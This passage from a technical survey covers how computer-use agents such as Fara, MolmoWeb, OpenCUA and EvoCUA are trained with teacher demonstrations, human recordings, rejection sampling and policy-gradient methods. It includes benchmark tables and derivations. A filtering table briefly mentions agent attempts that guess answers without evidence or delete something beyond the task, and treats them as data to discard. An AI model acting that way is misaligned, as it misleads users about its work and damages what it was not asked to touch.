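The $1 figure is for Fara-7B. Awadallah and colleagues estimated from a sample of 600 trajectories that generating and checking one cost $0.59 with OpenAI's o4-mini and $1.00 with GPT-5. Attempts passed the checks 43% of the time on simple tasks that an agent invented while exploring randomly chosen pages, but only 3% of the time on flight bookings, mostly because the attempts broke down partway through. Running the browsers through Browserbase, a commercial hosting service, raised the flight-booking rate to 11%. A usable flight demonstration therefore probably costs several times the average.

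Keeping only successful attempts also makes the data easier than the original set of tasks. About 70% of the 145,603 trajectories in Fara-7B's training data came from the simple exploration tasks, and the average trajectory had 6.9 steps. The successful flight trajectories averaged more than 20 steps, and trajectories for shopping lists of three to seven items averaged about 50.

The checks also let some failures through. Compared with human verdicts, Fara-7B's combined checks accepted 16.7% of failed attempts and rejected 18.4% of successful ones. At those rates, about 17% of the accepted demonstrations would be failures if the teacher succeeded on half of its attempts, and about 45% if it succeeded on a fifth.

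### Learning from a teacher on the web

Gupta and colleagues trained the first MolmoWeb, released in March 2026, on most of these sources in a single stage; MolmoWeb 2 later used two. The main teacher was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which read a text listing of each page.

| Data | Trajectories | Share of training mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini working alone | 70,000 | 35% |
| Gemini with a separate planner and checker | 35,000 | 18% |
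| Gemini practising single skills, such as filling in a form | 5,500 | 2% |
| A program following links | 16,000 | 2% |
| Human demonstrations | 36,000 | 18% |
| Single skills cut from human demonstrations | 116,000 | 5% |
| Locating elements in screenshots | – | 15% |
| Answering questions about screenshots | – | 5% |

The program that follows links is an easy way to get correct demonstrations. It clicks through a known route on a website, and a language model then writes an instruction that the route would satisfy. The data in the last two rows teaches the model to point and to read pages, and doesn't consist of trajectories.

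Fara-7B also learned from a teacher with access to the page's structure. The teacher was a team of agents in which one planned and supervised while another operated the browser. Awadallah and colleagues trained a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to do the whole job from screenshots.

For Fara1.5, Awadallah and colleagues made the teacher more like the student. They replaced the team of agents with a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which could take almost the same actions as the student. They also barred the teacher from skipping steps by writing complicated web addresses, such as one that already contains all the search filters. Smaller models struggle to reproduce such addresses, and a trajectory that uses one doesn't show how to operate the page. The new teacher completed 83% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 67% for the old one.

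Each Fara1.5 trajectory had to pass three checks. The first checked correctness, using the Universal Verifier on live sites. The second rated efficiency from 1 to 5 and required at least 4, because a student that imitates redundant clicks will be slow. The third checked that the agent had consulted the user where it should, for instance before an irreversible purchase. Web trajectories make up 60.0% of the final data. Another 12.8% come from six mock applications, including email and a calendar, and 12.5% cover forms and exchanges with a simulated user. Most of the rest is pointing tasks and questions about images. Fara1.5-9B trained for about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 chips.

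The table gives the success rates of these models and their teachers with a single attempt per task. Each student score is the average of three runs.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% | 31.3% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| MolmoWeb's main teacher | 85.6% | 44.8% |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% |
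| Fara1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Fara1.5's teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% |

On DeepShop, MolmoWeb-8B scored 42.3%, MolmoWeb-4B 35.6% and Fara-7B 26.2%. On WebTailBench, MolmoWeb-8B scored 49.5% and MolmoWeb-4B 43.8%, but Gupta and colleagues used a different judge from Microsoft's for that benchmark. All these scores depend on judges that can be lenient. Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's attempts on WebVoyager, and the reviewers put its success rate at 62%.

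Fara1.5-9B scores much higher than Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, but the gain can't be attributed to better demonstrations alone. Fara1.5 also started from Qwen3.5, a much newer model that could already do many web tasks.

The mock applications show more clearly what demonstrations can add. Fara-7B had almost no relevant examples to learn from, because it had trained only on the open web, where its teacher couldn't log in or send messages. It completed 18.8% of unseen tasks in the six applications. Fara1.5-9B, which had trained on other tasks in the same applications, completed 71.8%, and Fara1.5-9B's teacher completed 79.4%. Here too, the newer base model must account for some of the difference between the two models.

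None of these students matches its teacher, and Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as a rough upper bound for this kind of training. The bound isn't strict, because filtering removes many of the teacher's failures, so the student imitates attempts that are better than the teacher's average.

A developer may not need much data to get most of the benefit. Using an earlier version of the MolmoWeb data, Gupta and colleagues found that a model scored 44.5% on WebVoyager when trained on 1% of the data, 63.2% on 10%, and 68.5% on all of it. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore seem unlikely to bring large gains, even though MolmoWeb's four-attempt scores show that it had room to improve.

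### Human recordings

It would be natural to expect people to be the best teachers, since they still do many computer tasks more reliably than models. Yet the most direct comparison favours the model. Gupta and colleagues collected 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from a Gemini agent, using the same instructions, and trained a model on each set:

| Demonstrations | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
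|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 35.4% | 9.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini agent | 53.0% | 16.8% | 24.4% |

They suggest two reasons. First, people explore unfamiliar sites, so their recordings contain detours that a student model will imitate, while the agent reads the page's structure directly and takes a more consistent route. Second, people scroll by varying amounts, while the agent always scrolls by one full screen.

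Part of the gap may be an artefact of the test. The developers filtered their synthetic trajectories with WebVoyager's own judge, so the filtering could favour behaviour that this judge scores highly, and the gap is by far the largest on WebVoyager. But the Gemini data also gave better results on the other two benchmarks, so the filtering is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

In a separate experiment, adding 28,000 human trajectories to 106,000 synthetic ones changed the score only from 67.8% to 68.5% on WebVoyager and from 22.0% to 21.4% on Online-Mind2Web. A model trained on the human trajectories alone scored 27.8% on WebVoyager, less than the model trained on 2,700 trajectories. The two experiments used different tasks, which suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than a tenfold difference in quantity.

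Human recordings show what a person clicked but not why, so they also lack an important part of the training target. OpenCUA's dataset, AgentNet, has 22,625 human recordings from Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 27,000 recordings with only screenshots and actions, it completed just 4.4% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, which suggests that the missing reasoning matters a great deal.

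They then had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning, in three roles:

1. A reflector compares the screenshots before and after each action. If the action was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and training leaves that step out of the targets. If the action was right, it describes what changed.
2. A generator writes the thought for each step from the task, the earlier steps, the reflections and the action that the person took. It also sees a red marker at the point of the click and an enlarged view of the area, so that it doesn't describe the wrong button.
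3. A summariser rewrites vague task descriptions and scores each trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits the task.

OpenCUA doesn't require flawless recordings because the model can learn from corrections without learning the mistakes. Suppose a person opens the wrong menu, closes it and opens the right one. The model doesn't learn the first step, but it can learn from the second, where the thought describes the mistake and the action corrects it.

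With the full recipe and a similar number of trajectories, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B completed 18.5% of OSWorld tasks. Reflection explains only part of this improvement. In a test with 17,000 trajectories, a simpler style of reasoning gave 11.5% and the reflective style 15.3%. Varying the training targets also helped. Some targets contained only a short description of the action, some added the thought, and others also described the screen. Training on this mixture gave 18.5%, compared with 13.1% for targets with only thoughts and actions. The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, although its training data also included 8,000 trajectories from a system using OpenAI's o3.

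*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) enriches human recordings in another way, also for desktop agents. A recording shows one action for each screen, but often several would work. For example, a person can save a document with the menu, a toolbar button or a keyboard shortcut. The paper's method, Trajectory Boost, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose other actions at the steps of a human trajectory and adds them to the training data. Trained on only 312 trajectories enriched this way, PC Agent-E achieved a relative improvement of 141% over its base model and also outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

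That is a large improvement from 312 recordings, although relative gains look bigger when the starting score is low. Training on the enriched data worked much better than training on the human trajectories alone, and better than training directly on the teacher's trajectories. So a small set of human recordings may be most useful as a source of realistic situations, while a model supplies other ways to act in them.

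### When demonstrations make an agent worse

Training on human demonstrations can make an agent much worse. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an agent from ByteDance, on AgentNet's human demonstrations for one epoch (one pass through the data). Its success rate on OSWorld's desktop tasks fell from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%.

They then trained the same model on their own synthetic data, ProCUA-SFT, and it reached 45.0%. They produced this data with one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, in four steps:

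1. Software sets up a desktop with real content, such as one of 912 spreadsheets from online Excel forums or a group of related slide decks from a research archive.
2. Kimi looks at the desktop and proposes a task, along with yes-or-no conditions that the task depends on, such as whether a file called Q3.xlsx exists.
3. For part of the data, Kimi checks each condition in a separate call. If any of them fails, it proposes another task with the failed conditions in view.
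4. Kimi attempts the task, and each step becomes a training example with the same history format that the student will use.

Checking the conditions prevents the student from learning to act as if missing files existed. Because the same model proposes and attempts the tasks, they stay roughly within its abilities. The process produced 93,000 trajectories and 3.1 million examples.

Jung and colleagues blame AgentNet's effect on a narrow range of tasks, too few tasks that span several applications, and annotator mistakes. They also note that ProCUA-SFT's trajectories are longer, averaging about 30 steps compared with AgentNet's 18.6, and use the keyboard more. Clicks make up about 41% of ProCUA-SFT's actions, compared with 63% of AgentNet's. Keyboard shortcuts avoid the errors that come from clicking a few pixels off target.

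They didn't test these explanations separately, and some look weaker given their own figures. About 74% of the ProCUA trajectories they profiled also use a single application. The median lengths are close too, at 19 actions for ProCUA and 17 steps for AgentNet, so the difference in means comes largely from some very long trajectories.

Similarity to the benchmark may explain more. Nearly half of the labelled ProCUA trajectories use LibreOffice programs, which feature heavily in OSWorld, and some training desktops start from OSWorld's example set-ups. ProCUA-SFT is also much larger, and its full run lasted about 4,800 steps, compared with 750 for AgentNet. Size can't be the full explanation, though, because after about 700 steps on ProCUA-SFT the model was already back to its original level, at 27.3%.

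The model trained on ProCUA-SFT also did badly early in that run, scoring 11.7% before it recovered. Further training on any new source of demonstrations may initially disrupt what an agent has already learned, perhaps because the agent has to adopt a new style of thoughts and actions. The data then has to be good enough to make up for that disruption.

This would also reconcile the result with OpenCUA's. Wang and colleagues trained general models that could do very few desktop tasks, using largely the same human recordings mixed with general text and image data. Their 7-billion-parameter agent reached 26.6% on OSWorld-Verified, about where UI-TARS started on the original OSWorld. The same data can therefore improve a weak model and still hold back one that is already a fairly good agent. Developers should test the starting model before training and compare early checkpoints with it.

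Jung and colleagues compared ways to choose trajectories for a run of about 700 steps. Sampling evenly across combinations of applications scored highest on OSWorld, at 30.9%, compared with 27.3% without any balancing and 24.9% when balancing the types of action. The ranking is tentative because OSWorld has only 369 tasks, which gives each score a standard error of more than two points.

### Situations the teacher never reached

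Even perfect demonstrations show only the screens that the demonstrator reached. If the model picks 12 April instead of 12 March, it has no example of noticing the date on the results page and going back. It's then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from its training data.

The total error from this can grow with the square of the task's length. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that an error rate of ε per step can lead to a total error of order ε*T*² over *T* steps. This is because a first mistake at step *t* can spoil the remaining *T* − *t* steps, and summing ε(*T* − *t*) over the task gives about ε*T*²/2.

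For example, an agent might make a mistake on 1% of steps and, in the worst case, never recover, so that every later step is wasted. It would then waste an average of 4.2 steps on a 30-step task, compared with 0.3 if it could correct each mistake immediately, and 15.2 steps on a 60-step task, compared with 0.6.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured the gap in coding agents, which face the same problem. It compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two students, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on Claude's trajectories. The researchers converted each step into a numerical summary of its content and measured the distance between the students' steps and Claude's. For both students, the distance grew as the trajectories went on, while different samples of Claude's own trajectories stayed close together. A larger distance doesn't necessarily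 mean the student made a mistake, since it can take another valid route, but it does mean that the demonstrations become less relevant as the task continues.

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student attempts the task, the teacher gives the right action for the situations the student reached, and the developer adds these corrections to the training data. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also uses a variant in which the student begins a task and the teacher takes over partway through. In the flight search, the teacher would start with April already selected and would have to fix it. However, the developer needs access to the teacher throughout training, whereas a fixed set of demonstrations can be reused for many training runs.

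Ordinary demonstrations contain some recoveries from errors, because teachers make mistakes too. When Fara-7B's supervising agent noticed a loop, it changed its instructions, and the student could learn from the steps that broke the loop. In a sample of ProCUA trajectories, about 64% return to an earlier screen at least once, often to retry something. But in *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on a desktop agent, Tencent's Hy Frontier Team observes that recoveries remain rare in training data, because short tasks in one application are cheaper to produce.

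Filtering can make examples of error recovery even rarer. Fara1.5's efficiency check rejects trajectories with many unnecessary actions, which are often the ones where the teacher made a mistake and recovered. OpenCUA avoids this trade-off by keeping the mistake in the history but excluding it from the loss, so the student sees the recovery without learning to make the error. Even then, the data covers only errors the demonstrator made. People rarely click a few pixels to the left of a checkbox without noticing, so human recordings will seldom show how to recover from that error.

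## Rejection sampling: fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts

A model's own attempts contain many mistakes that demonstrations rarely show. Rejection sampling uses the successful attempts as training data, so developers need no new demonstrations and little new code.

### The algorithm

One round has six steps:

1. Freeze the current model and run it *k* times on each task, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
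2. Check every attempt with a verifier or judge, and drop the failures.
3. Drop successes that wasted many steps, or exclude the wasted steps from the loss.
4. Limit how many attempts remain for each task.
5. Fine-tune on the rest, usually mixed with earlier data so that the model doesn't forget it.
6. Start again with the new model.

Filtering the attempts matters a great deal. *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a paper on long agent tasks, fine-tuned the language model GLM-4.6 on two equal-sized sets of its own attempts, one filtered and one unfiltered. The model averaged 0.421 across several benchmarks after training on the filtered set, but only 0.205 after training on the unfiltered set, which was well below its original level.

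Many papers also use "rejection sampling" to mean filtering a teacher's attempts. For example, *Marathoner* (2026) had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, then trained another model on the 40,820 attempts (about 26%) that passed every test. This is distillation with a filter, much like the training of Fara-7B. By contrast, *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing examples for a model's prompt, trained each of three models on 4,000 of its own successes, sampled from the frozen model with a fixed number of attempts per task.

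When a model trains on its own attempts, the examples are already in its own style, but it can't learn from them to do anything it has never done. If the model hasn't found the "Nonstop" filter in any of its attempts, only a teacher can supply an example of using it.

### Yield and the drift towards easy tasks

If the model completes a task with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts give *kp* successes on average, and at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With eight attempts per task:

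| Success rate on the task | Chance of at least one success | Average successes | Average kept, at most two per task | Average kept, at most one per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 99.9% | 4.8 | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 100% | 7.6 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Without a limit on the number of successful attempts kept per task, a task that the model completes 60% of the time adds six times as many attempts to the training data as one that it completes 10% of the time. A limit of two per task reduces this ratio to 2.6, and a limit of one reduces it to about 1.8.

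The imbalance can grow from round to round. Suppose half of the tasks have a success rate of 10% and the other half 60%. The harder half supplies 14% of the successful attempts. If training on this data raises the easier tasks to 90% but the harder ones only to 12%, the harder half's share falls to 12% in the next round. Harder tasks usually take more steps, and each step is a training example, which partly offsets the imbalance.

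Easy tasks can be useful training data. In the WebGym experiments, which also trained only on successful attempts, easy tasks worked better than a harder mix because they covered many more sites. The limit probably helps most by keeping near-identical attempts at the same task from crowding out more varied ones.

Developers can also give harder tasks more attempts. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the model needs four attempts at a task that it completes 60% of the time, but 29 at one that it completes 10% of the time. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train desktop agents. Their system increases the number of attempts in steps, lowers the required success rate at each step, and stops once the model meets it. For instance, it might stop after four attempts if three succeed, and otherwise continue to 16 attempts and require only four successes.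 This saves computing time on tasks that the model already does well. However, the extra successes on hard tasks are also the most likely to be failures that the judge wrongly accepted.

### What the gap between one and four attempts shows

On Online-Mind2Web, the 8-billion-parameter MolmoWeb completes 35.3% of tasks in a single attempt and 60.5% in at least one of four attempts. The gap gives an idea of how much rejection sampling could add. If training made every attempt as good as the best of four, the single-attempt rate would rise by about 25 points. The remaining 39.5% of tasks would supply no training examples with four attempts each, though some would with more.

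Gupta and colleagues estimated the four-attempt rate from five runs per task. If *c* of *m* runs succeed, the estimate for a task is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. A task with one success in five runs counts as 80%, because four of the five possible sets of four runs include the success. A task with two or more successes counts as 100%.

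After fine-tuning, the model's success rate could be below or above 60.5%. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success, so judge errors inflate the four-attempt rate more than the single-attempt rate. Developers also can't train on the benchmark's tasks, so any improvement has to carry over from other tasks. But what the model learns from its successes may also let it complete tasks it couldn't before. For example, an agent that gets better at dismissing cookie banners will do better on most sites.

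The same experiments suggest that developers should prefer several short attempts to one long attempt. On WebVoyager, the model completed 86.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts of up to 30 steps, compared with 78.2% in one attempt of up to 100 steps.

### The link to policy gradients

Rejection sampling looks like plain imitation, but its first update is also a reinforcement learning update. Policy-gradient methods change the weights in the direction that increases the expected reward:

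∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ) ∇log π_θ(τ)]

Here log π_θ(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of everything the model wrote in attempt τ. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures drop out. With ρ as the model's success rate, this leaves

∇*J*(θ) = ρ · E[∇log π_θ(τ) | success]

Supervised fine-tuning on the successes moves the weights in the direction given by the expectation on the right. Russo (2026) proves this equivalence in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the version for a finite batch. If three of eight attempts succeed, the policy-gradient update is exactly 3/8 of the fine-tuning update, so the two differ only in step size.

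This policy gradient has no baseline. A success counts as 1 however easy the task, and a failure counts as 0, whereas methods with a baseline, such as GRPO, make the actions in failed attempts less likely. Without a baseline, even a task that the model always completes adds noise to the gradient. The true gradient for that task is zero because its success rate can't rise, but the sampled attempts still push the weights towards whichever valid routes the model happened to take.

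The equivalence also requires developers to keep every success and sum the loss over all its tokens. Capping the number of successes kept per task, filtering steps and averaging the loss over tokens all change the weighting, often for good reason.

After the first step, the model has changed but the attempts haven't. According to Russo, further training moves the model towards a fixed target, which is the old policy conditioned on success:

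π₊(*a* | *s*) = π_old(*a* | *s*) · *Q*(*s*, *a*) / *V*(*s*)

*V* is the old model's chance of success from state *s*, and *Q* is its chance after taking action *a* there. Suppose the flight agent opens the correct month 80% of the time and completes the task in 75% of those attempts, but never succeeds after opening the wrong month. Its success rate is 60%. The agent opens the correct month in every successful attempt, so a model that imitated these attempts perfectly would always open it and would succeed 75% of the time.

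The improvement is much smaller when an action only slightly affects the outcome. Suppose the agent uses a search box and a menu equally often, and succeeds 50.5% of the time with the search box and 49.5% with the menu. The search box then appears in 50.5% of successes, so imitating them perfectly would raise the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always using the search box would raise it to 50.5%. Russo uses these probabilities to show how cautious the method is. Under the same theory, perfect imitation never lowers the success rate, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to real training, where data is limited and the fit is imperfect.

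### What the method loses

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, so the model learns nothing directly from them. If the model fails every attempt at a task by clicking a button that does nothing, the task adds no training data, so it can't correct the mistake. When some attempts succeed, training on them makes that click less likely only by making other actions more likely.

Dropping failures does make training more stable, because the objective then has an upper bound. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that including negative examples from an older model removes this bound, which can cause training to break down completely.

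The method also has no way to make the model explore. An action enters the training data only if it appears in a successful attempt, and Russo notes that progress could stall if the model settles into a narrow set of behaviours.

Finally, the data becomes outdated as the model changes. The successes remain valid examples for imitating the old model at its best, and developers can train on them many times without generating new attempts, but they don't show the current model's errors. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason, points out that the set of successes is also finite, so the model can overfit to it. An updated model would pass the check more often, so it could produce new successes with fewer attempts.

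Some projects therefore alternate between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. *EvolveSearch* (2025), which trains a web-search agent, collects high-reward attempts from reinforcement learning, fine-tunes the base model on them and then resumes reinforcement learning. Entropulse, a method for desktop agents, does something similar to restore variety in the agent's actions.

### When to keep a flawed success

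An attempt can pass the check despite serious flaws, and the right response depends on the flaw:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent opened the wrong page, noticed and went back | Keep the attempt, but exclude the wrong step from the loss |
| It scrolled or clicked several times to no effect | Keep it without those steps, or drop it if they make up most of the attempt |
| It guessed the answer without finding evidence | Drop it |
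| It finished the task but also deleted something else | Drop it |

A check of the final result can't distinguish these cases. *WebWatcher* (2025), which trains a research agent, uses GPT-4o to review each step and discards attempts that reached a correct answer by guessing. *SoftwareGym* (2026) has separate judges score the outcome and the process of each computer-use attempt, and requires at least 0.8 on both.

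Step-level filtering keeps the useful parts of a flawed success. In *WebSTAR*, He, Chawla and colleagues (2025) tested it on a teacher's attempts at web tasks. OpenAI's computer-use-preview model made 16 attempts at each of 1,326 tasks, and GPT-4o accepted 13,338 of them as successes. OpenAI's o4-mini then compared each action with three alternatives and scored it from 0 to 10. The loss for an attempt is

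*L*(θ) = −Σₙ *m*ₙ log π_θ(*t*ₙ, *a*ₙ | *x*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ and *a*ₙ are the thought and action at step *n*, *x*ₙ is everything the model sees at that step, and *m*ₙ is 1 if the score is above 5 and 0 otherwise. As in OpenCUA, the mistakes stay in the history but don't count in the loss.

o4-mini accepted fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only those 46,000 steps averaged 39.6% on ten WebVoyager sites, compared with 29.9% when trained on all 97,000. The filter helped even though people disagreed with it on 27 of 100 sampled steps. They rejected 11 of the 47 steps that o4-mini had accepted and accepted 16 of the 53 that it had rejected.

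Filtering steps doesn't always help, however. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tried it on a teacher's attempts at coding tasks. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to find harmful steps and tested the trained models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
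| The same, without harmful steps in the failures | 32.2% |
| The same, without harmful steps in either | 29.4% |

So failed attempts can be useful once a filter has removed their worst steps, but filtering the successes made the result worse. One possible reason is that the successes contained little to remove, since Claude flagged only 4.1% of their steps. Many of those flags were also wrong. In a hand-labelled sample, only 60% of the steps Claude flagged as harmful were harmful. Part of the drop may be noise, as training runs with different random seeds differed by about 1.1 points. Still, the contrast with WebSTAR suggests that developers should inspect a sample of successes first, and filter the steps only if many steps are bad.

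### Keeping the successful part of a failed attempt

Rejection sampling wastes the most work on long tasks, because one late error makes the whole attempt fail. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking each part of a task separately. Its agents call software tools instead of operating a screen, and its tasks have a median of 20 subtasks, each with its own verifier. If a subtask fails, the system discards that part, restores the history and data from just before it, and retries only that subtask. When every subtask has passed, the system joins the successful parts into one training trajectory.

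Retrying individual subtasks instead of the whole task can save a lot of work. If an agent completes each of 20 subtasks 90% of the time, a full attempt succeeds 12% of the time, and four full attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. With up to four tries at each subtask, the agent completes the whole task 99.8% of the time and needs about 22 subtask attempts on average.

Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of training trajectories, so their results don't reflect this higher yield. With up to three retries, retrying subtasks gave scores 1.85 points higher on Toolathlon-Verified and 2.17 points higher on AutomationBench, two benchmarks of long tool-use tasks. On a third, Claw-Eval, the results were nearly equal. The gains probably come from having harder tasks in the data, whereas full attempts mostly succeed on easier ones.

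The attempts came from Kimi K3, so this too is distillation, though the procedure would work equally well with a model's own attempts. The paper's results for its 14-billion-parameter model show how much this stage contributed compared with the reinforcement learning that followed:

| Model | BFCL V4 | τ²-Bench | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 41.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% |
| After fine-tuning on the joined trajectories | 59.7% | 64.0% | 35.2% |
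| After reinforcement learning | 62.2% | 67.6% | 43.8% |

For a computer-use agent, this method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, such as a virtual machine with snapshots. Live websites can't be rolled back this way. The joined trajectories also contain fewer examples of the agent recovering from mistakes, because the system erases failed subtasks instead of letting the agent repair them.

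### Results from BrowserAgent and EvoCUA

In *BrowserAgent*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and then rejection sampling, with no reinforcement learning. Their agent answers questions by browsing an offline copy of Wikipedia, and reads a text listing of each page instead of a screenshot. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,300 trajectories from GPT-4.1. The resulting model then answered each question in two training sets four times.

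They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others, which removes most of the easy ones. A question that the model answers correctly 95% of the time has only a 19% chance of producing both right and wrong answers in four attempts. For each remaining question they chose the correct attempt with the most steps, reasoning that more steps reflect deeper thinking. This makes some sense for research questions, where another page can add evidence, but on a booking site it would favour attempts with unnecessary steps. The final training set combined 1,073 of these attempts with 80% of the original demonstrations.

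Averaged over six test sets, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 12.4% to 39.4% with supervised fine-tuning and to 40.7% with rejection sampling. More than half of the last gain comes from six more correct answers on Bamboogle, a test set of only 125 questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether further training on the old demonstrations alone would have helped as much. BrowserAgent outscored Search-R1, an agent trained with reinforcement learning that averaged 34.8%, even before rejection sampling. The results are therefore weak evidence for rejection sampling.

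EvoCUA provides better evidence, though on desktop tasks. Xue and colleagues began with about 1,000 high-quality trajectories to teach the model the action format and a pattern of reasoning. They then used rejection sampling with step filtering, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. For DPO they found the step where a failed attempt departed from a successful one, and trained the model to prefer the better action there. The table shows the gain from each stage on OSWorld-Verified, in percentage points:

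| Stage | EvoCUA-32B | Score so far | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.0% | – |
| More complete set of actions | +4.84 | 45.8% | – |
| Initial fine-tuning | +2.62 | 48.5% | +2.14 |
| Rejection sampling | +3.13 | 51.6% | +3.69 |
| DPO | +3.21 | 54.8% | +3.02 |
| Second round of rejection sampling and DPO | +1.90 | 56.7% | +1.82 |

OSWorld is small enough that a three-point gain on one model could be chance, but the similar gain on the second model makes that less likely. DPO then added another gain of about the same size, which suggests that the failures discarded by rejection sampling contained a lot of useful information.

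In a separate experiment, Xue and colleagues trained an early version of the 72-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling alone. It scored 2.61 points higher than the starting model after a first round with 20,000 samples, 6.79 higher after a second with 226,000, and 8.12 higher after a third with a million. Each round also used more data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from repeating the process and how much from the extra data.

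Xue and colleagues report that filtering becomes essential over several rounds. Without it, their models gave conflicting actions for the same screen or clicked the same point endlessly. The agent stopped early when trained on too many examples of declaring success, and never stopped when trained on too few. Mixing in general data didn't fully prevent forgetting. EvoCUA-32B fell from 78.1% to 68.1% on MMMU, a test of questions about images. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to general data that didn't match the model's style of reasoning.

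They also concluded that repeated training needs attempts from the current model, because older data can change the weights in ways that are hard to reverse. Their best result with rejection sampling alone doesn't quite fit this, because the third round trained the starting model again on data pooled from all three rounds. Old successes are evidently still useful for imitation, although by then more than four times as much data added only 1.3 points.

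## On-policy reinforcement learning from web interaction

On-policy reinforcement learning uses the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards. The updated model generates each new batch of attempts, so the training data continues to reflect its current mistakes.

### From expected reward to an update

The goal is to maximise the expected reward, *J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ)], where θ stands for the model's weights and *R*(τ) is the reward for trajectory τ. The probability of a trajectory depends on both the model and the website:

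*P*_θ(τ) = *P*(*s*₀) · Πₜ π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) · *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is everything the model receives at step *t*, including its history, and *a*ₜ is what it writes in response. The policy π_θ gives the probability of that response, and the last factor is the probability that the site then shows a particular page.

Nobody can calculate that last factor for a live website, but the update doesn't need it. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the website's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. This leaves the same policy gradient as before, now written as a sum over steps:

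∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward lets failures count too:

∇*J*(θ) = E[(*R*(τ) − *b*) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Subtracting the baseline *b* doesn't change the expected gradient as long as *b* doesn't depend on the actions in the attempt. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making one more likely makes others less likely, and the baseline term averages out to zero. But a good baseline makes individual updates much less noisy. For a task with a 90% success rate and *b* = 0.9, a success counts for 0.1 and a failure for −0.9.

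An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward from the current state. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and that its predictions are harder to make reliable as tasks get longer. Still, Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO with their corrected rewards to raise a desktop agent's success rate on OSWorld from 28.3% to 43.2%.

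*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems. GRPO uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as its baseline, so it needs no critic.

### The GRPO update

The model makes *G* attempts at a task, and attempt *i* earns a reward *R*ᵢ. Its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Every response in the attempt gets this same advantage. In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues train their agent to minimise

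*L*(θ) = −(1/*G*) Σᵢ Σₜ (1/|*y*ᵢₜ|) Σₖ min(*w*ᵢₜₖ *A*ᵢ, clip(*w*ᵢₜₖ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) *A*ᵢ)

*w*ᵢₜₖ = π_θ(*y*ᵢₜₖ | *s*ᵢₜ, earlier tokens) / π_old(*y*ᵢₜₖ | *s*ᵢₜ, earlier tokens)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y*ᵢₜ | The model's response at step *t* of attempt *i* |
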